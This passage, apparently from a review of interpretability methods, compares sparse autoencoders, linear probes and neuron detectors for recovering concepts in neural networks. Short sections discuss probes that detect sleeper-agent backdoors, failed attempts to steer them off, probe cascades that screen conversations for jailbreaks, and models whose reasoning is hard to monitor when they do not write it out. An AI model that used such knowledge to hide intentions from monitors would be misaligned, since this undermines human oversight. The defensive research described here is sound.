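Curves also undermine the uniqueness theorems. One can divide a ring into seven stretches or ten, starting anywhere, and reconstruct it about equally well, so two SAEs may divide it differently without either being wrong. Bhalla and colleagues suggest grouping latents by whether they fire together or exclude one another, after allowing for how often each fires. On three known shapes, this method grouped the latents correctly, whereas comparing their directions did not. It also found a shape nobody was looking for, which tracks the degree of measurement uncertainty in scientific writing. They describe the procedure as a workaround, because latents that respond to several things blur the groups.

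*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* replies that if single-direction concepts tend to occur together in certain patterns, their sums can trace out a curve even when the directions are unrelated. It shows small sets of latents that reproduce the shapes for dates and colours. On this view, the ring is real but is made of simpler parts. The theory also predicts that related latents will stop resembling one another once an SAE has enough latents and a loose enough sparsity rule. For latents that detect the first letters of words, the median similarity did fall, from 0.144 with 32,768 latents to 0.008 with 131,072. Bhalla and colleagues' SAEs had at most 16 latents for each dimension of Llama's activations, or about 65,000, so larger ones might conceivably have shown less dilution. Nobody has run both analyses on the same network at the same sizes. Until someone does, recovery recall for a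 concept like temperature will depend on whether one counts it as a single concept, which current SAEs mostly miss, or as a family of narrower ones, many of which they find.

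## Experiments where the true concepts are known

Nobody can count the concepts in a network that learned them from data, so researchers who want to measure recovery recall directly usually put known concepts into a network. Their list of these concepts also lets them calculate recovery precision.

The simplest approach leaves out the network. The researcher chooses a set of directions, randomly decides which concepts each imaginary input contains, and adds the matching directions to get an activation vector. The SAE receives only these vectors. Another approach is to write a program and compile it into a network's weights, so that the program's variables are the concepts. A third is to train an ordinary network on a game and use a program to compute the state of the game at every move. Games provide weaker ground truth, because the researcher knows that there is a knight on f3 but not whether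 the network represents it. If an SAE has no latent for the knight, the SAE may have missed it, or the network may not represent it.

### Recovery from artificial activations

Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random concept directions in a 100-dimensional space and put about 20 concepts in each input, at strengths that varied moderately around 1. They gave every SAE 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones. These are the correct numbers, which nobody could supply for a real network. They scored each concept by the highest cosine similarity between its direction and that of any latent.

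They compared TopK with three other SAE designs. BatchTopK applies TopK's limit to a whole batch, so some inputs can have more active latents than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent and sets activations below it to zero. Matryoshka trains nested groups of latents. Each group has to reconstruct the activations using only its own latents, which pushes general concepts into the smallest group.

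When all concepts were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them and the other three designs recovered almost none. Only 3 of the 3,200 concepts had a similarity above 0.8 to any BatchTopK latent. Those three designs still explained about 67% of the variance in the activations. The paper attributes TopK's success to its strict limit on how many latents can be active for each input, which leaves fewer other solutions for training to settle on.

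In a second version, the most common concepts appeared in about one input in 16 and the rarest in one in 316,000, a spread closer to what people see in real SAEs. TopK recovered 43% of the concepts, and the other three recovered 7–9% each. Explained variance was about 0.71 for all four. Nearly all the concepts they found were among the most frequent, which is consistent with the recovery principle, although Matryoshka found a few more moderately frequent concepts and missed some of the most common ones.

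These percentages give equal weight to a concept that appears in one in 16 inputs and one that appears in one in 316,000. With this spread of frequencies, the most common 8% of concepts account for about 55% of all occurrences, and the most common 43% account for almost 99%. If TopK found exactly the most common concepts, it missed more than half of the concepts but very little of what a typical input contained. That may be good enough for summarising ordinary inputs, but it doesn't help someone looking for a concept that the network seldom uses.

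### How reconstruction can succeed without recovery

Rare concepts contribute little variance, so an SAE can leave them out and still reconstruct well. This explains the results of the second version of the experiment but not the first. In the first version, all concepts were equally common, yet three SAE designs reconstructed two thirds of the variance with the wrong directions.

The likely reason is that 3,200 directions are a lot for a 100-dimensional space. If 3,200 directions are chosen at random, the one best aligned with a given activation vector will typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.34 with it, and so account for 0.34², or 12%, of its squared length. One can then subtract that part and find the direction that best fits the remainder. If each of 20 such steps removes 12% of the squared length that is left, the final remainder is 0.88²⁰, or about 8%. Twenty well-chosen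 directions from an irrelevant dictionary can therefore account for roughly nine tenths of the squared length of almost any vector. An SAE's encoder will do worse because it has to choose its latents in a single step, but it can still reconstruct activations fairly well without finding any true directions. Korznikov and colleagues also found that SAEs with directions frozen at random values reconstruct a fair part of a real language model's activations.

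The example from Cui and colleagues in which opposed concepts partly cancelled out is another case of activations being reconstructed well while the concepts are recovered badly. The loss doesn't measure this error because it compares the reconstructed activations with the original ones, not the latents with the concepts' true strengths.

### Higher scores with a different method and easier data

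*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports much better recovery with ConSDL, a method that has no encoder. For each input, ConSDL searches step by step for the sparse strengths that best reconstruct the activation vector, then re-estimates those strengths without the sparsity penalty, which biases them downwards. It then adjusts the directions, with a penalty on latents that are active together and point nearly the same way. With 12,288 latents on a small language model, training took about ten times as long per token as for a TopK SAE.

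The researchers generated activations with 768 dimensions and about 60 concepts per input, and varied the number of concepts and the spread of their frequencies. The table gives the average cosine similarity between each true direction and the latent matched to it, with no latent matched twice. In the long-tailed rows, a concept's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank.

| Concepts | Frequencies | ReLU | TopK | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | ConSDL |
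|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | equal | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| 3,072 | long-tailed | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| 9,216 | equal | 0.78 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.99 |
| 9,216 | long-tailed | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.94 |
| 12,288 | equal | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.98 |

The two papers disagree less than their headline results suggest, because ordinary SAEs did well only in the easiest setting. Part of the gap comes from measurement, since an average similarity of 0.75 doesn't mean an SAE has recovered 75% of the concepts. Choi and colleagues also tried three sparsity limits for TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka and reported the best.

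Their data are also less crowded, so there is less interference. With 20 concepts present at strength 1 in 100 dimensions, the false readings along the directions of absent concepts have a typical size of √(20/100), or 0.45. About 40 of the 3,180 absent concepts will then read above 1, the correct reading for a present concept. With 60 concepts present in 768 dimensions, the typical size is 0.28, and only about 2 absent concepts will read above 1, even with 12,288 concepts in total.

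The biggest difference may be how rare the concepts are. In Choi and colleagues' hardest setting, the rarest concept still appears in about one input in 2,000, or about 500 of their million training vectors. Just over half of the concepts in Korznikov and colleagues' long-tailed data are rarer than that. Nobody has run ConSDL on those data, so we can't conclude from its near-perfect scores that it would find these rarer concepts.

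Every method in a row of the table had the same data, so easier data can't explain why ConSDL beats the SAEs. The vectors evidently contained enough information to recover the directions, but the SAEs failed to extract it. TopK recovered nearly all of 3,200 equally common concepts in 100 dimensions, but almost none of 12,288 in 768 dimensions. The second case had half as many concepts per dimension, so crowding doesn't fully explain TopK's results. Neither paper accounts for this, though differences in training are an obvious possible cause.

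Choi and colleagues also tested whether an SAE's errors came from its directions or its encoder, by keeping the directions of trained SAEs and replacing only their encoders with a step-by-step search. For the ReLU SAE with 3,072 equally common concepts, the average correlation between estimated and true strengths rose from 0.83 to 0.98, which showed that the directions were right and the encoder had estimated the strengths poorly. For TopK with 12,288 concepts, the correlation stayed at 0.02 because the directions were wrong, which a better search cannot correct.

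Without a list of true concepts, one can train the same method several times from different random starting points and check whether the runs agree. Across the artificial settings, agreement between runs on directions had a correlation of 0.90 with recovery of the true directions. But runs can also agree on a wrong answer: in one setting with 3,072 concepts, an SAE that picks its latents one after another had a similarity of 0.60 between runs but 0.25 with the true concepts. On activations from two vision models and two small language models, ConSDL's runs had an average similarity of 0.84, compared with 0.73 for TopK, which is good evidence that ConSDL is stable but weaker evidence that it recovers the true concepts.

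### Absorption, hedging and the wrong sparsity

SAEs tend to go wrong in a few recognisable ways, and small examples show why training rewards these errors.

In absorption, a latent for a specific concept replaces the latent for a more general concept on some texts. Suppose that "animal" and "dog" have perpendicular directions of length 1, and that a text about a dog contains both at strength 1. A correct SAE needs two active latents for that text. But an SAE can also learn a "dog" latent that points halfway between the two directions, and reconstruct the text exactly with that latent alone, at strength √2. This lowers the sparsity penalty from 2 to 1.41, and the "animal" latent no longer needs to fire on texts about dogs. If 40 of 100 animal texts are about dogs, the "animal" latent has a label precision of 1 and a label recall of 0.6. All the texts on which it fires are about animals, so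 someone reading them would have no reason to suspect that dogs are missing.

Hedging occurs when an SAE's dictionary is too small and the concepts are correlated, so that a latent learns a direction that belongs to no single concept. Suppose that 40% of texts contain a recipe, another 10% contain a recipe and mention an oven, and the rest contain neither. The two concepts have perpendicular directions, but the SAE has only one latent for them. If the latent points along "recipe", it reconstructs the first group perfectly but misses the oven in the second, for an average squared error of 0.1. If it tilts about 13 degrees towards "oven", the error rises slightly on the first group but falls much more on the second, and the average drops to 0.076. Training therefore favors the tilted direction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that SAEs for language models always face this problem, since their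 dictionaries are too small.

A wrongly set sparsity level can cause the same damage in a dictionary of the right size. Suppose an SAE has two latents for two concepts but may use only one per input. If 40% of inputs contain the first concept alone, 40% the second alone and 10% both, one of the latents also has to cover the inputs with both, and its best direction is again tilted by about 13 degrees. A limit that is too loose causes a different error. If an input contains only one concept, and that concept's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the direction of an absent concept, the absent concept's latent gets a score of 0.3. A strict limit would stop this latent from firing, but a loose one lets it fire, which lowers its label precision.

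### Artificial data with hierarchies and correlations

The concepts in Korznikov and colleagues' data occur independently, so there are no hierarchies to cause absorption and no correlated concepts to cause hedging. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark, SynthSAEBench, includes both hierarchies and correlated concepts. Of its 16,384 concepts, 10,880 belong to 128 hierarchies, in which a child can be active only if its parent is, and two children of the same parent are never active together. About 34 concepts are active at a time in a 768-dimensional space.

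The benchmark pairs each latent with the true concept whose direction is closest, and measures how well the latent detects that concept. The best design, Matryoshka, reached an F1 of about 0.88. Allowing more active latents raised label recall and lowered label precision in every design. Probes trained with the correct labels for the 4,096 most common concepts averaged an F1 of 0.974, with precision of 0.98 and recall of 0.97. The activations therefore contained the information needed to detect these concepts, and a simple classifier could extract it when trained with labels.

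Reconstruction was again a poor guide to recovery. The SAE that picks its latents one after another explained the most variance but scored poorly on recovery. As the researchers packed the same concepts into fewer dimensions, its explained variance rose while its recovery fell. It apparently used accidental overlaps between directions to improve the reconstruction, much as the random dictionary does in the calculation above.

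Results on this benchmark also depend on who trains the SAEs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso ranked Matryoshka first for the quality of its latents. Korznikov and colleagues tested four designs on the same benchmark, with their own training settings and a slightly different score, and Matryoshka came last. With 20 active latents, its average similarity to the true directions was 0.31, compared with 0.64 for TopK. A single set of results on artificial data is therefore weak evidence that one design is better than another.

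### Networks trained on games

Experiments on artificial activations do not show whether a trained network would arrange its concepts in a similar way. To study this, Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on networks that had learned chess and Othello from lists of moves, in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models* (2024). They used a program to compute facts about the board, such as which piece stood on which square. One of their scores, coverage, was the best F1 that any latent achieved for each fact, averaged over all the facts. Another measured how much of the board could be reconstructed from latents that identified facts with high precision. The SAEs recovered many facts about the board, but scored below probes trained on labelled positions.

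*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies a smaller game in which the player has to discover a hidden rule. Nine coloured shapes lie on a board, and the player puts them one at a time into four buckets. One of two possible rules determines which bucket accepts which shape. The two rules never assign the same shape to the same bucket, so one attempt is enough to tell them apart. A small transformer learned to try one rule and switch to the other if the game rejected its move. The researchers then trained an SAE on the activation vectors from which the network chose its moves.

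They tested the latents against eight concepts, namely the four shapes and the four buckets that the network could choose. For latent j with activation z_j, and a concept c that equals 1 when it is present, precision is

Prec(j, c) = P(c = 1 | z_j > 0).

This is label precision as defined earlier. The researchers then collected all the latents whose precision for c was at least τ into a group D_c(τ), and calculated recall for the group:

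Recall(c, τ) = P(at least one latent in D_c(τ) is active | c = 1).

With τ at 0.8, they obtained these averages over 10,000 moves that they had kept out of training.

| Concepts | Recall of the group | Precision of the group |
|---|---|---|
| Four shapes | 0.785 | 0.722 |
| Four buckets | 1.000 | 0.513 |
| All eight | 0.892 | 0.617 |

The bucket groups had perfect recall, but when they fired, they were wrong nearly as often as they were right. A detector that fired on every move would also have had a recall of 1, with an average precision of 0.25. A group can be much less precise than its members, because the members tend to fire correctly on the same moves and wrongly on different ones. Suppose ten latents all fire on the same 8 correct moves, and each also fires on 2 wrong moves of its own. Each has a precision of 0.8, but the group fires on 8 correct moves and 20 wrong ones, for a precision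 of 0.29.

The scoring is generous in other ways. The formula sets no minimum number of firings, so a latent that fires on a single move has a precision of 1 for whatever shape and bucket that move involved. The SAE has more than 8,700 latents for 256 dimensions, which leaves room for many such accidents. It was also trained partly to predict the network's choice of move, which is what the eight concepts describe. The table has no score for the hidden rule, the most interesting thing the network has to infer. The evidence for that consists of examples, such as a latent that fires when the network opens by putting a circle into bucket 1. This move succeeds about half the time, as expected if it tests one of the two rules. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their group scores can hide redundancy, and limit their conclusions to this two-rule game.

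### Compiled networks

In a compiled network, researchers know both which concepts the network represents and how it uses them. Tracr, which Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, translates short programs into the weights of a transformer. For example, a program might read a string of letters and report, at each position, what share of the letters so far were "x". The network then has one variable for "this letter is x" and another for the running share, and the compiler records where each is stored. If a method returns a component for the first variable, a researcher can ablate it and check whether the running share changes as it should under the program. Artificial activations don't allow this test, because there is no network to use the concepts. Networks trained on games can be ablated, but nobody knows in advance what the correct result would be.

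Compiled weights, however, look unlike trained ones. Tracr normally gives each variable its own dimensions, so there is no superposition to undo, and a short program has only a handful of variables. InterpBench, by Gupta and colleagues (2024), has weights more like those of ordinary networks because it trains transformers to follow a known program. Both are mainly useful for testing methods that trace how a network computes its answer. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso note that InterpBench is not directly applicable to SAEs.

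### How closely these settings resemble a language model

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard success on artificial data as a minimum standard. Every concept in SynthSAEBench is a direction, as the linear representation hypothesis requires, so an SAE that fails there is very unlikely to work on a language model, where some concepts may not be directions. Korznikov and colleagues argue similarly that correlations between concepts would only make their task harder. This reasoning is mostly sound, but real networks could be easier in some respects. Both sets of artificial directions start out random, whereas Elhage and colleagues' toy network learned to arrange its directions to limit interference. If large networks do the same, random directions may overstate the difficulty.

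The settings are partly guesswork. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose the amount of overlap between directions to be about what a billion concepts would produce in Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model, but nobody knows whether that model has a billion concepts or a hundred thousand. They say the strength of correlations and the depth of hierarchies are also unknown, and they warn that real networks may have properties nobody has thought to include.

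Success on artificial data doesn't seem to carry over fully to real models. ConSDL's runs agree less on real activations than on artificial ones. Choi and colleagues suggest this may be because real activations involve more concepts, more uneven frequencies or concepts that are not single directions. TopK clearly won in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial experiment but had no such advantage on a real language model, and they conclude that its success was an artefact of the simplified data. The failures carry over better, as researchers have also found good reconstruction alongside poor latents, a trade-off between precision and recall, and scores below those of supervised probes in SAEs for language models.

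Artificial concepts also have no names. Concept 1,347, for example, is a direction and a frequency, so one can test whether an SAE finds it but not whether a person or a language model would label it correctly. Chanin checked common SAE scores against a known answer, including scores based on probes and ablation. One of these measures how well ablating latents removes a bias from a probe. When many latents were ablated at once, this score fell as true quality rose. Chanin could not check the score for automatically written labels because it needs real text.

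## Probes tested against human-labelled concepts

Probes avoid the problem of nameless concepts because people choose a concept, such as "is about a politician", and label inputs for it before training begins. Barez and colleagues describe a wave of probing studies between 2016 and 2019, in which researchers tried to read grammatical categories, semantic roles or sentence length from a layer's activations.

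### How a linear probe works

The investigator runs each labelled input through the network and records its activation vector h at one layer, together with a label y, which is 1 if the input has the concept and 0 if it does not. A language model produces a separate vector for every token, meaning a word or piece of a word. Many researchers use the last one, because by then the network has read the whole text. A linear probe turns the vector into a score and the score into a probability:

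s = w·h + b

p = 1/(1 + e^(−s))

Here w holds one weight per unit and b is a constant. If three units have activations 2, 0 and 1, the weights are (1.5, −0.5, 2) and b is −4, then s = 3 + 0 + 2 − 4 = 1 and p = 0.73. Logistic regression, the usual way of training a probe, chooses w and b to minimise the average loss over inputs, where the loss is −log p for an input with the concept and −log(1 − p) for an input without it. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the input has the concept and 1.31 if it lacks it. Most researchers add a penalty on the squares of the weights (L2), which shrinks them all, or on their absolute values (L1), which sets many of them to zero.

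High accuracy on the training inputs is little evidence that a probe has found a concept. A layer may have thousands of units, and a linear probe trained on fewer examples than units can usually fit any labels perfectly, even random ones. The investigator therefore measures accuracy on a test set of inputs not used in training. Choices such as the layer or the strength of the penalty are made on a third set, the validation set, because choosing whichever option scores best on the test set would inflate the result.

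Training and testing a probe requires only one layer's activations and the matching labels, not the network's weights or gradients. But a probe trained on one network generally won't work on another.

High held-out accuracy shows that a flat boundary in activation space separates most inputs with the concept from most inputs without it, at least for inputs like those in the sample. The boundary may still follow another property that correlates with the concept. If every contract in the data is longer than every other text, a probe that detects only length will look like a probe for contracts until someone tests it on short contracts. Low accuracy is also ambiguous, because the network might represent the concept in another layer or along a curve.

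### Information the network does not use

The activation vector is computed from the input, so it may contain almost everything about the input in some form. Finding a concept there is surprising only if a simple probe can detect it, and even then the rest of the network may not use it. Suppose a layer has two units, the second unit's activation is 1 when the text is in French and 0 otherwise, and the later layers use only the first unit. A probe will identify French texts perfectly, but ablating the second unit will not change the output.

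Even when the network uses a concept, the probe's direction can be the wrong one to intervene on. Suppose one unit has activation c + n and another has activation n, where c is the strength of the concept and n is unrelated variation. The best probe subtracts the second activation from the first, which gives c exactly, so its direction is (1, −1). The concept affects only the first unit, so the concept's direction is (1, 0). Adding the probe's direction to the activations would also lower the second unit.

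In *Amnesic Probing* (2021), Yanai Elazar and colleagues tested whether a model uses the properties that a probe can decode from its representations. They removed the information a linear probe relied on and measured how much the model's predictions changed. A probe's accuracy on a property was a poor predictor of how much removing that property changed the predictions.

Backdoored models are trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic built a probe from a few questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", each answered once with yes and once with no. The resulting direction detected the misbehaviour almost perfectly. In *Ghost Hunt*, a forum post of November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models by pushing their activations along a direction built from the same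 questions, but this worked no better than using random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, though a user would not normally know the trigger. The failure doesn't prove that the models don't use the question-based direction, since the strength or layer of the push may have been wrong, but the questions that worked well for detection evidently gave little help with control.

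### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe can also score well by memorising. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), when researchers were mostly probing for properties of single words. In a control task, the researcher gives each distinct word the same random label wherever it occurs. Because the labels are random, the network cannot represent them as a concept, and a probe can predict them only by memorising each word's label. The paper defines selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

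Suppose the real task is to tell nouns from other words, the control task also has two labels, and 80% of the words in the test texts occurred in the training texts. A probe with a large hidden layer might memorise the label of every word in the training texts. On the control task it would get those 80% right and half of the rest by chance, for an accuracy of 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.90. If it scores 0.95 on nouns, its selectivity is 0.05. A linear probe might score 0.94 on nouns and 0.65 on the control task, for a selectivity of 0.29. The linear probe is slightly less accurate, but memorisation is a much less plausible explanation of its score. Hewitt and Liang found that popular probes with hidden layers had low selectivity and that linear probes were more selective, which is one reason linear probes are now standard.

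Selectivity depends on the amount of training data, and it doesn't measure whether the network uses the concept. Control tasks also require something to recur between the training and test inputs. When every input is a different news article, random labels give held-out accuracy near chance for any probe, so a control task can't show that a supposed probe for contracts is actually detecting length. Testing the probe on inputs where length and contracts are uncorrelated can show this.

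### When labels are scarce

An investigator with few labels can write pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, and average the differences between their activation vectors. Whatever the two prompts share cancels out, so a handful of pairs may be enough. The sleeper-agent probe uses this method. However, the average also includes anything else that consistently differs within the pairs. If one prompt always ends in "yes" and the other in "no", the average includes the difference between those words.

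Another option is to have a language model label the texts, or write texts with and without the concept. Its random mistakes do less harm than its systematic ones. If it gets 20% of labels wrong at random, the majority label on each side of the true boundary is still correct, and more data will largely make up for the noise. If it marks every text containing the word "liability" as a contract, the probe will learn to detect that word. A test set labelled by the same model will not expose the error, so people have to label some of the test texts. If they label 100 and the probe gets 90 right, the margin of error is about six percentage points, which is small enough to reveal a bad failure.

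Unsupervised probes use no labels at all. The best known comes from *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), by Collin Burns and colleagues, who wanted to find out whether a model represents a statement as true. They turned each question into two statements, one answering yes and one answering no, and trained a probe to give them probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that minimise

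[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should if exactly one answer is true. The second term rules out the trivial solution of giving both answers a probability of 0.5.

However, many properties other than truth also meet these demands. A probe can reach a loss of exactly zero by tracking any yes-or-no property of the question, such as whether it mentions an animal. It only has to give the "yes" version a probability of 1 and the "no" version 0 when there is an animal, and the reverse when there isn't. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proved this in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023) and showed that probes learn such properties in practice. When they added one of two irrelevant words to each text at random, unsupervised probes often learned which word they had added, and when a prompt included somebody's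 opinion, the probes could learn the opinion. Even a probe that finds truth cannot determine which side is "true", because swapping the two sides leaves the loss unchanged. The problem resembles the unidentifiable dictionaries described earlier, and a few labels remove much of it.

### Probes compared with SAE latents

Probes built on SAE latents might need fewer labels, and tolerate more wrong ones, than probes built on raw activations. If the SAE has already separated the concepts, the probe only has to pick out the relevant latents, instead of weighing thousands of activations that mix concepts together. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no tasks, mainly with Gemma-2-9B, a small open language model from Google. The tasks included recognising front-page headlines, basketball players, happy tweets and correct answers to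 science questions.

They recorded last-token activations at layer 20, where ordinary probes did best. For the SAE probes, they passed these activations through published SAEs with about 16,000, 131,000 or a million latents. They kept the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between training inputs with and without the concept, and trained an L1-penalised logistic regression on them. The SAE probes therefore used the same labels as the baselines, which were five standard classifiers trained directly on the activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network.

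The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen input with the concept gets a higher score than a randomly chosen input without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUC needs no threshold, which makes comparisons fair, but it does not measure label precision or label recall. A probe with a high AUC can still have low label precision if the concept is rare.

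With enough methods to choose from, some SAE probe will score best on any given test set by luck. The researchers therefore chose methods for each task by validation AUC, without using the test results. They picked the best method once from the ordinary classifiers alone and once from a list that also included SAE probes, then compared the test AUC of the two picks. Noisy labels and changed test inputs make validation scores misleading, so for those conditions they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

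| Condition | What varied | Effect of using SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | up to 1,024 balanced training examples | slightly worse |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | no meaningful gain at any size |
| Imbalanced classes | 5% to 95% of examples with the concept | no meaningful gain at any ratio |
| Noisy labels | 0% to 50% of training labels flipped | no meaningful gain at any level |
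| Changed test inputs | eight tasks, with new languages or altered names, for example | often worse |

In the standard condition, SAE probes had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks. But adding them to the candidate probes slightly lowered average test performance, so some of these wins were probably luck. The scarce-data result counts most against SAEs, because ready-made concepts should have helped most when data was scarce.

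Kantamneni and colleagues examined three tasks on which SAE probes had done poorly with changed inputs, to find out why. One language model described the top eight latents for each task, and another ranked the descriptions by relevance. For detecting the phrase "living room", the second model ranked a latent for "mentions of living rooms" first and one for objects and materials in scientific experiments last. Keeping only the top-ranked latent raised the AUC on changed inputs by 0.024 for this task and by 0.052 for one on whether a text answers a question, so some latents had reflected accidents of the training data. The researchers concluded that recognising politicians required all eight latents. Reading the labels can remove some errors, but a concept that people name with one word may be spread over several latents.

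AxBench, a benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues (2025), gave a similar result using synthetic texts. According to *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark generates texts with and without each of 500 concepts. In tests with Gemma-2-2B's activations, four simpler methods detected the concepts better than the SAE did. They included logistic regression and asking a language model whether the concept was present, which requires no access to activations. Because its texts are synthetic, AxBench is a weaker test of performance on messy real text than the 113 tasks, but it covers many more concepts.

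Earlier, in 2024, Anthropic had slightly better results with SAEs when it trained classifiers to recognise material about biological weapons. SAE latents worked better than raw activations in a few scenarios, but Anthropic still called raw activations a strong baseline, and possibly the better choice where performance matters most.

### Finding concepts and tracking them

Peng and colleagues, three of whom also wrote *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, accept these results but argue that the tests used SAEs for the wrong task. In each test, the SAE had to detect a concept that someone had already named. In their view, SAEs are for finding concepts that nobody has listed, and other methods are better at tracking a concept once it has a name.

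They explain the poor detection results by saying that an SAE's output contains less information about a text than the activations it reconstructs. It certainly can't contain more. But discarding information can help when examples are few, if that information is mostly noise, and the test with scarce labels was run in the hope that it would. So the loss of information alone doesn't explain the result. The SAE must also have discarded information the probes needed, or spread it over many latents. This fits the results on artificial data, where probes trained with labels detected common concepts better than the best SAE's latents did.

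Their evidence for discovery comes mainly from two projects. In the first, researchers studied what makes people click on news headlines. They trained an SAE on text embeddings, selected the latents that predicted engagement, and had a language model label them. The labels became hypotheses, such as that headlines expressing surprise get more clicks. This procedure gave more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, prompting a language model, or the same pipeline without the SAE, and human raters found them more helpful. In the second project, Anthropic researchers studied how a language model writes a rhyming couplet. After the model finished a first line ending in "grab it", but before it began the second, latents for "rabbit" and for words rhyming with "it" were active. The second line ended in "rabbit". Changing the activations confirmed that the model was planning its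 rhyme. Training a probe for this would have been hard, because nobody knew which concept to label or where in the text to look for it.

The argument also explains why unreliable latents can still be useful for discovery. Once a latent has led researchers to consider "surprise", people or a language model can label the headlines for surprise directly and check the hypothesis without the latent. Missing half of the surprising headlines does not affect this check, whereas a detector with the same recall would miss half of its targets.

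The distinction fits most of the published results, but it has weak points. Spotting an accidental pattern in a dataset and noticing that its labels are poor both count as finding something nobody has listed. Kantamneni and colleagues tried both, and SAEs looked promising until simple methods without SAEs did about as well. So SAEs aren't automatically better at discovery, and each application needs its own comparison. The headline project has one, whereas the evidence for the rhyming latents is an intervention, which shows that the model used them but not that only a dictionary could have found them.

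The headline project also reveals little about what a network uses, because its embeddings serve as a convenient summary of the texts and a latent succeeds if it describes the headlines well. To recover a network's own concepts, the latents must also match those concepts. Checking each discovery can catch wrong labels but not missing concepts. An auditor who finds no latent for deception can't conclude that the network doesn't represent it, since the SAEs tested on artificial data tended to miss the rarer concepts. If a concept can be named, training a probe is therefore a better test of whether the network represents it than searching a dictionary.

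The two methods work best in sequence. A dictionary suggests a concept, people label examples of it, and a probe trained on those examples detects it. Peng and colleagues allow that SAEs may also improve at detection, and say that their argument is based on what SAEs do well now.

### Neurons as detectors

An investigator with no labelled examples and no SAE can look for a suitable neuron. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) reports that the activations of a set of "safety neurons" can predict whether a model's response will be harmful before the model writes it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, tested how much can be achieved without training anything. A companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, argues that single neurons are easier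 to interpret than earlier work assumed.

One method used three kinds of information about each neuron in several open models: the passages that activate it most, an automatically written description, and a readout of what it contributes to the model's output. Either an AI agent or a simple similarity search used this information to choose neurons relevant to a kind of harmful text, and the activations of those neurons then served as the detector. These detectors generally beat keyword search and ranking texts by their similarity to a query, but they usually did less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

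Labels are evidently still worth having, but a new kind of misuse may have no labelled examples at first, and then keyword search is the realistic alternative. Running the neuron detector takes only the chosen neurons' activations, but reading out each neuron's contribution requires the weights, and finding its top passages means running a lot of text through the model. A probe needs labels but not the weights, so it is the better choice for someone who can read one layer of a closed model and has a few hundred labelled texts. Someone with an open model and no labels may do better with neurons. Dictionaries aren't the only tool for discovery, since Shone and Dunlap also found that neurons help an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that someone has trained further.

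### Probes in deployed systems

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both deployed cascades that start with a probe to screen real conversations for misuse, according to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026), a research digest. A cascade checks everything with a detector that needs little compute and passes suspicious cases to one that needs more. A probe suits the first stage because the model computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds little more than one multiplication per unit. The digest reports that this screening takes orders of magnitude less compute than having a language model read every conversation, and that it is robust enough for production against jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards).

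The second stage can raise precision substantially. Suppose that 100 of a million requests are harmful, and that a probe flags 95 of them along with 1% of the harmless ones. It flags about 10,100 requests in total, so its label recall is 0.95 but its label precision is below 0.01. Blocking everything it flags would block about 10,000 harmless requests. If a language model then checks the flagged requests, keeps 90 of the 95 harmful ones and wrongly keeps 1% of the others, about 190 remain, and precision rises to 0.47. The language model needs more compute than the probe, but it reads only about 1% of the requests. It cannot recover the five harmful requests that the probe missed, so the probe needs a low threshold. The calculation is optimistic if the probe and the language model tend to misclassify the same requests.

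Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic therefore considers it more urgent to improve and deploy methods that inspect activations directly. Probes are an obvious candidate, but labels are hardest to get when a model doesn't write out its reasoning. People can label a request for bomb-making instructions by reading it, but to label an intention that a model never writes down, they have to create situations in which they know what the model intends, such as by planting a backdoor. A probe trained on planted intentions may not recognise ones that arise in ordinary training.

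## Labels assigned from activations, tested on new inputs

Probing means choosing a concept and looking for a direction that detects it, whereas labelling means choosing a component and looking for words to describe it. Labelling doesn't require the investigator to guess the concept in advance, but it does require inputs that contain the concept and a way to recognise it in them. The procedures differ mainly in how much of this recognition people have to do beforehand. The most demanding uses images in which people have outlined the objects, while the least demanding has a language model read ordinary text. In every procedure, a label can fit the inputs it was based on and fail on others, so it needs to be tested on new ones.

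### Overlap with outlined regions

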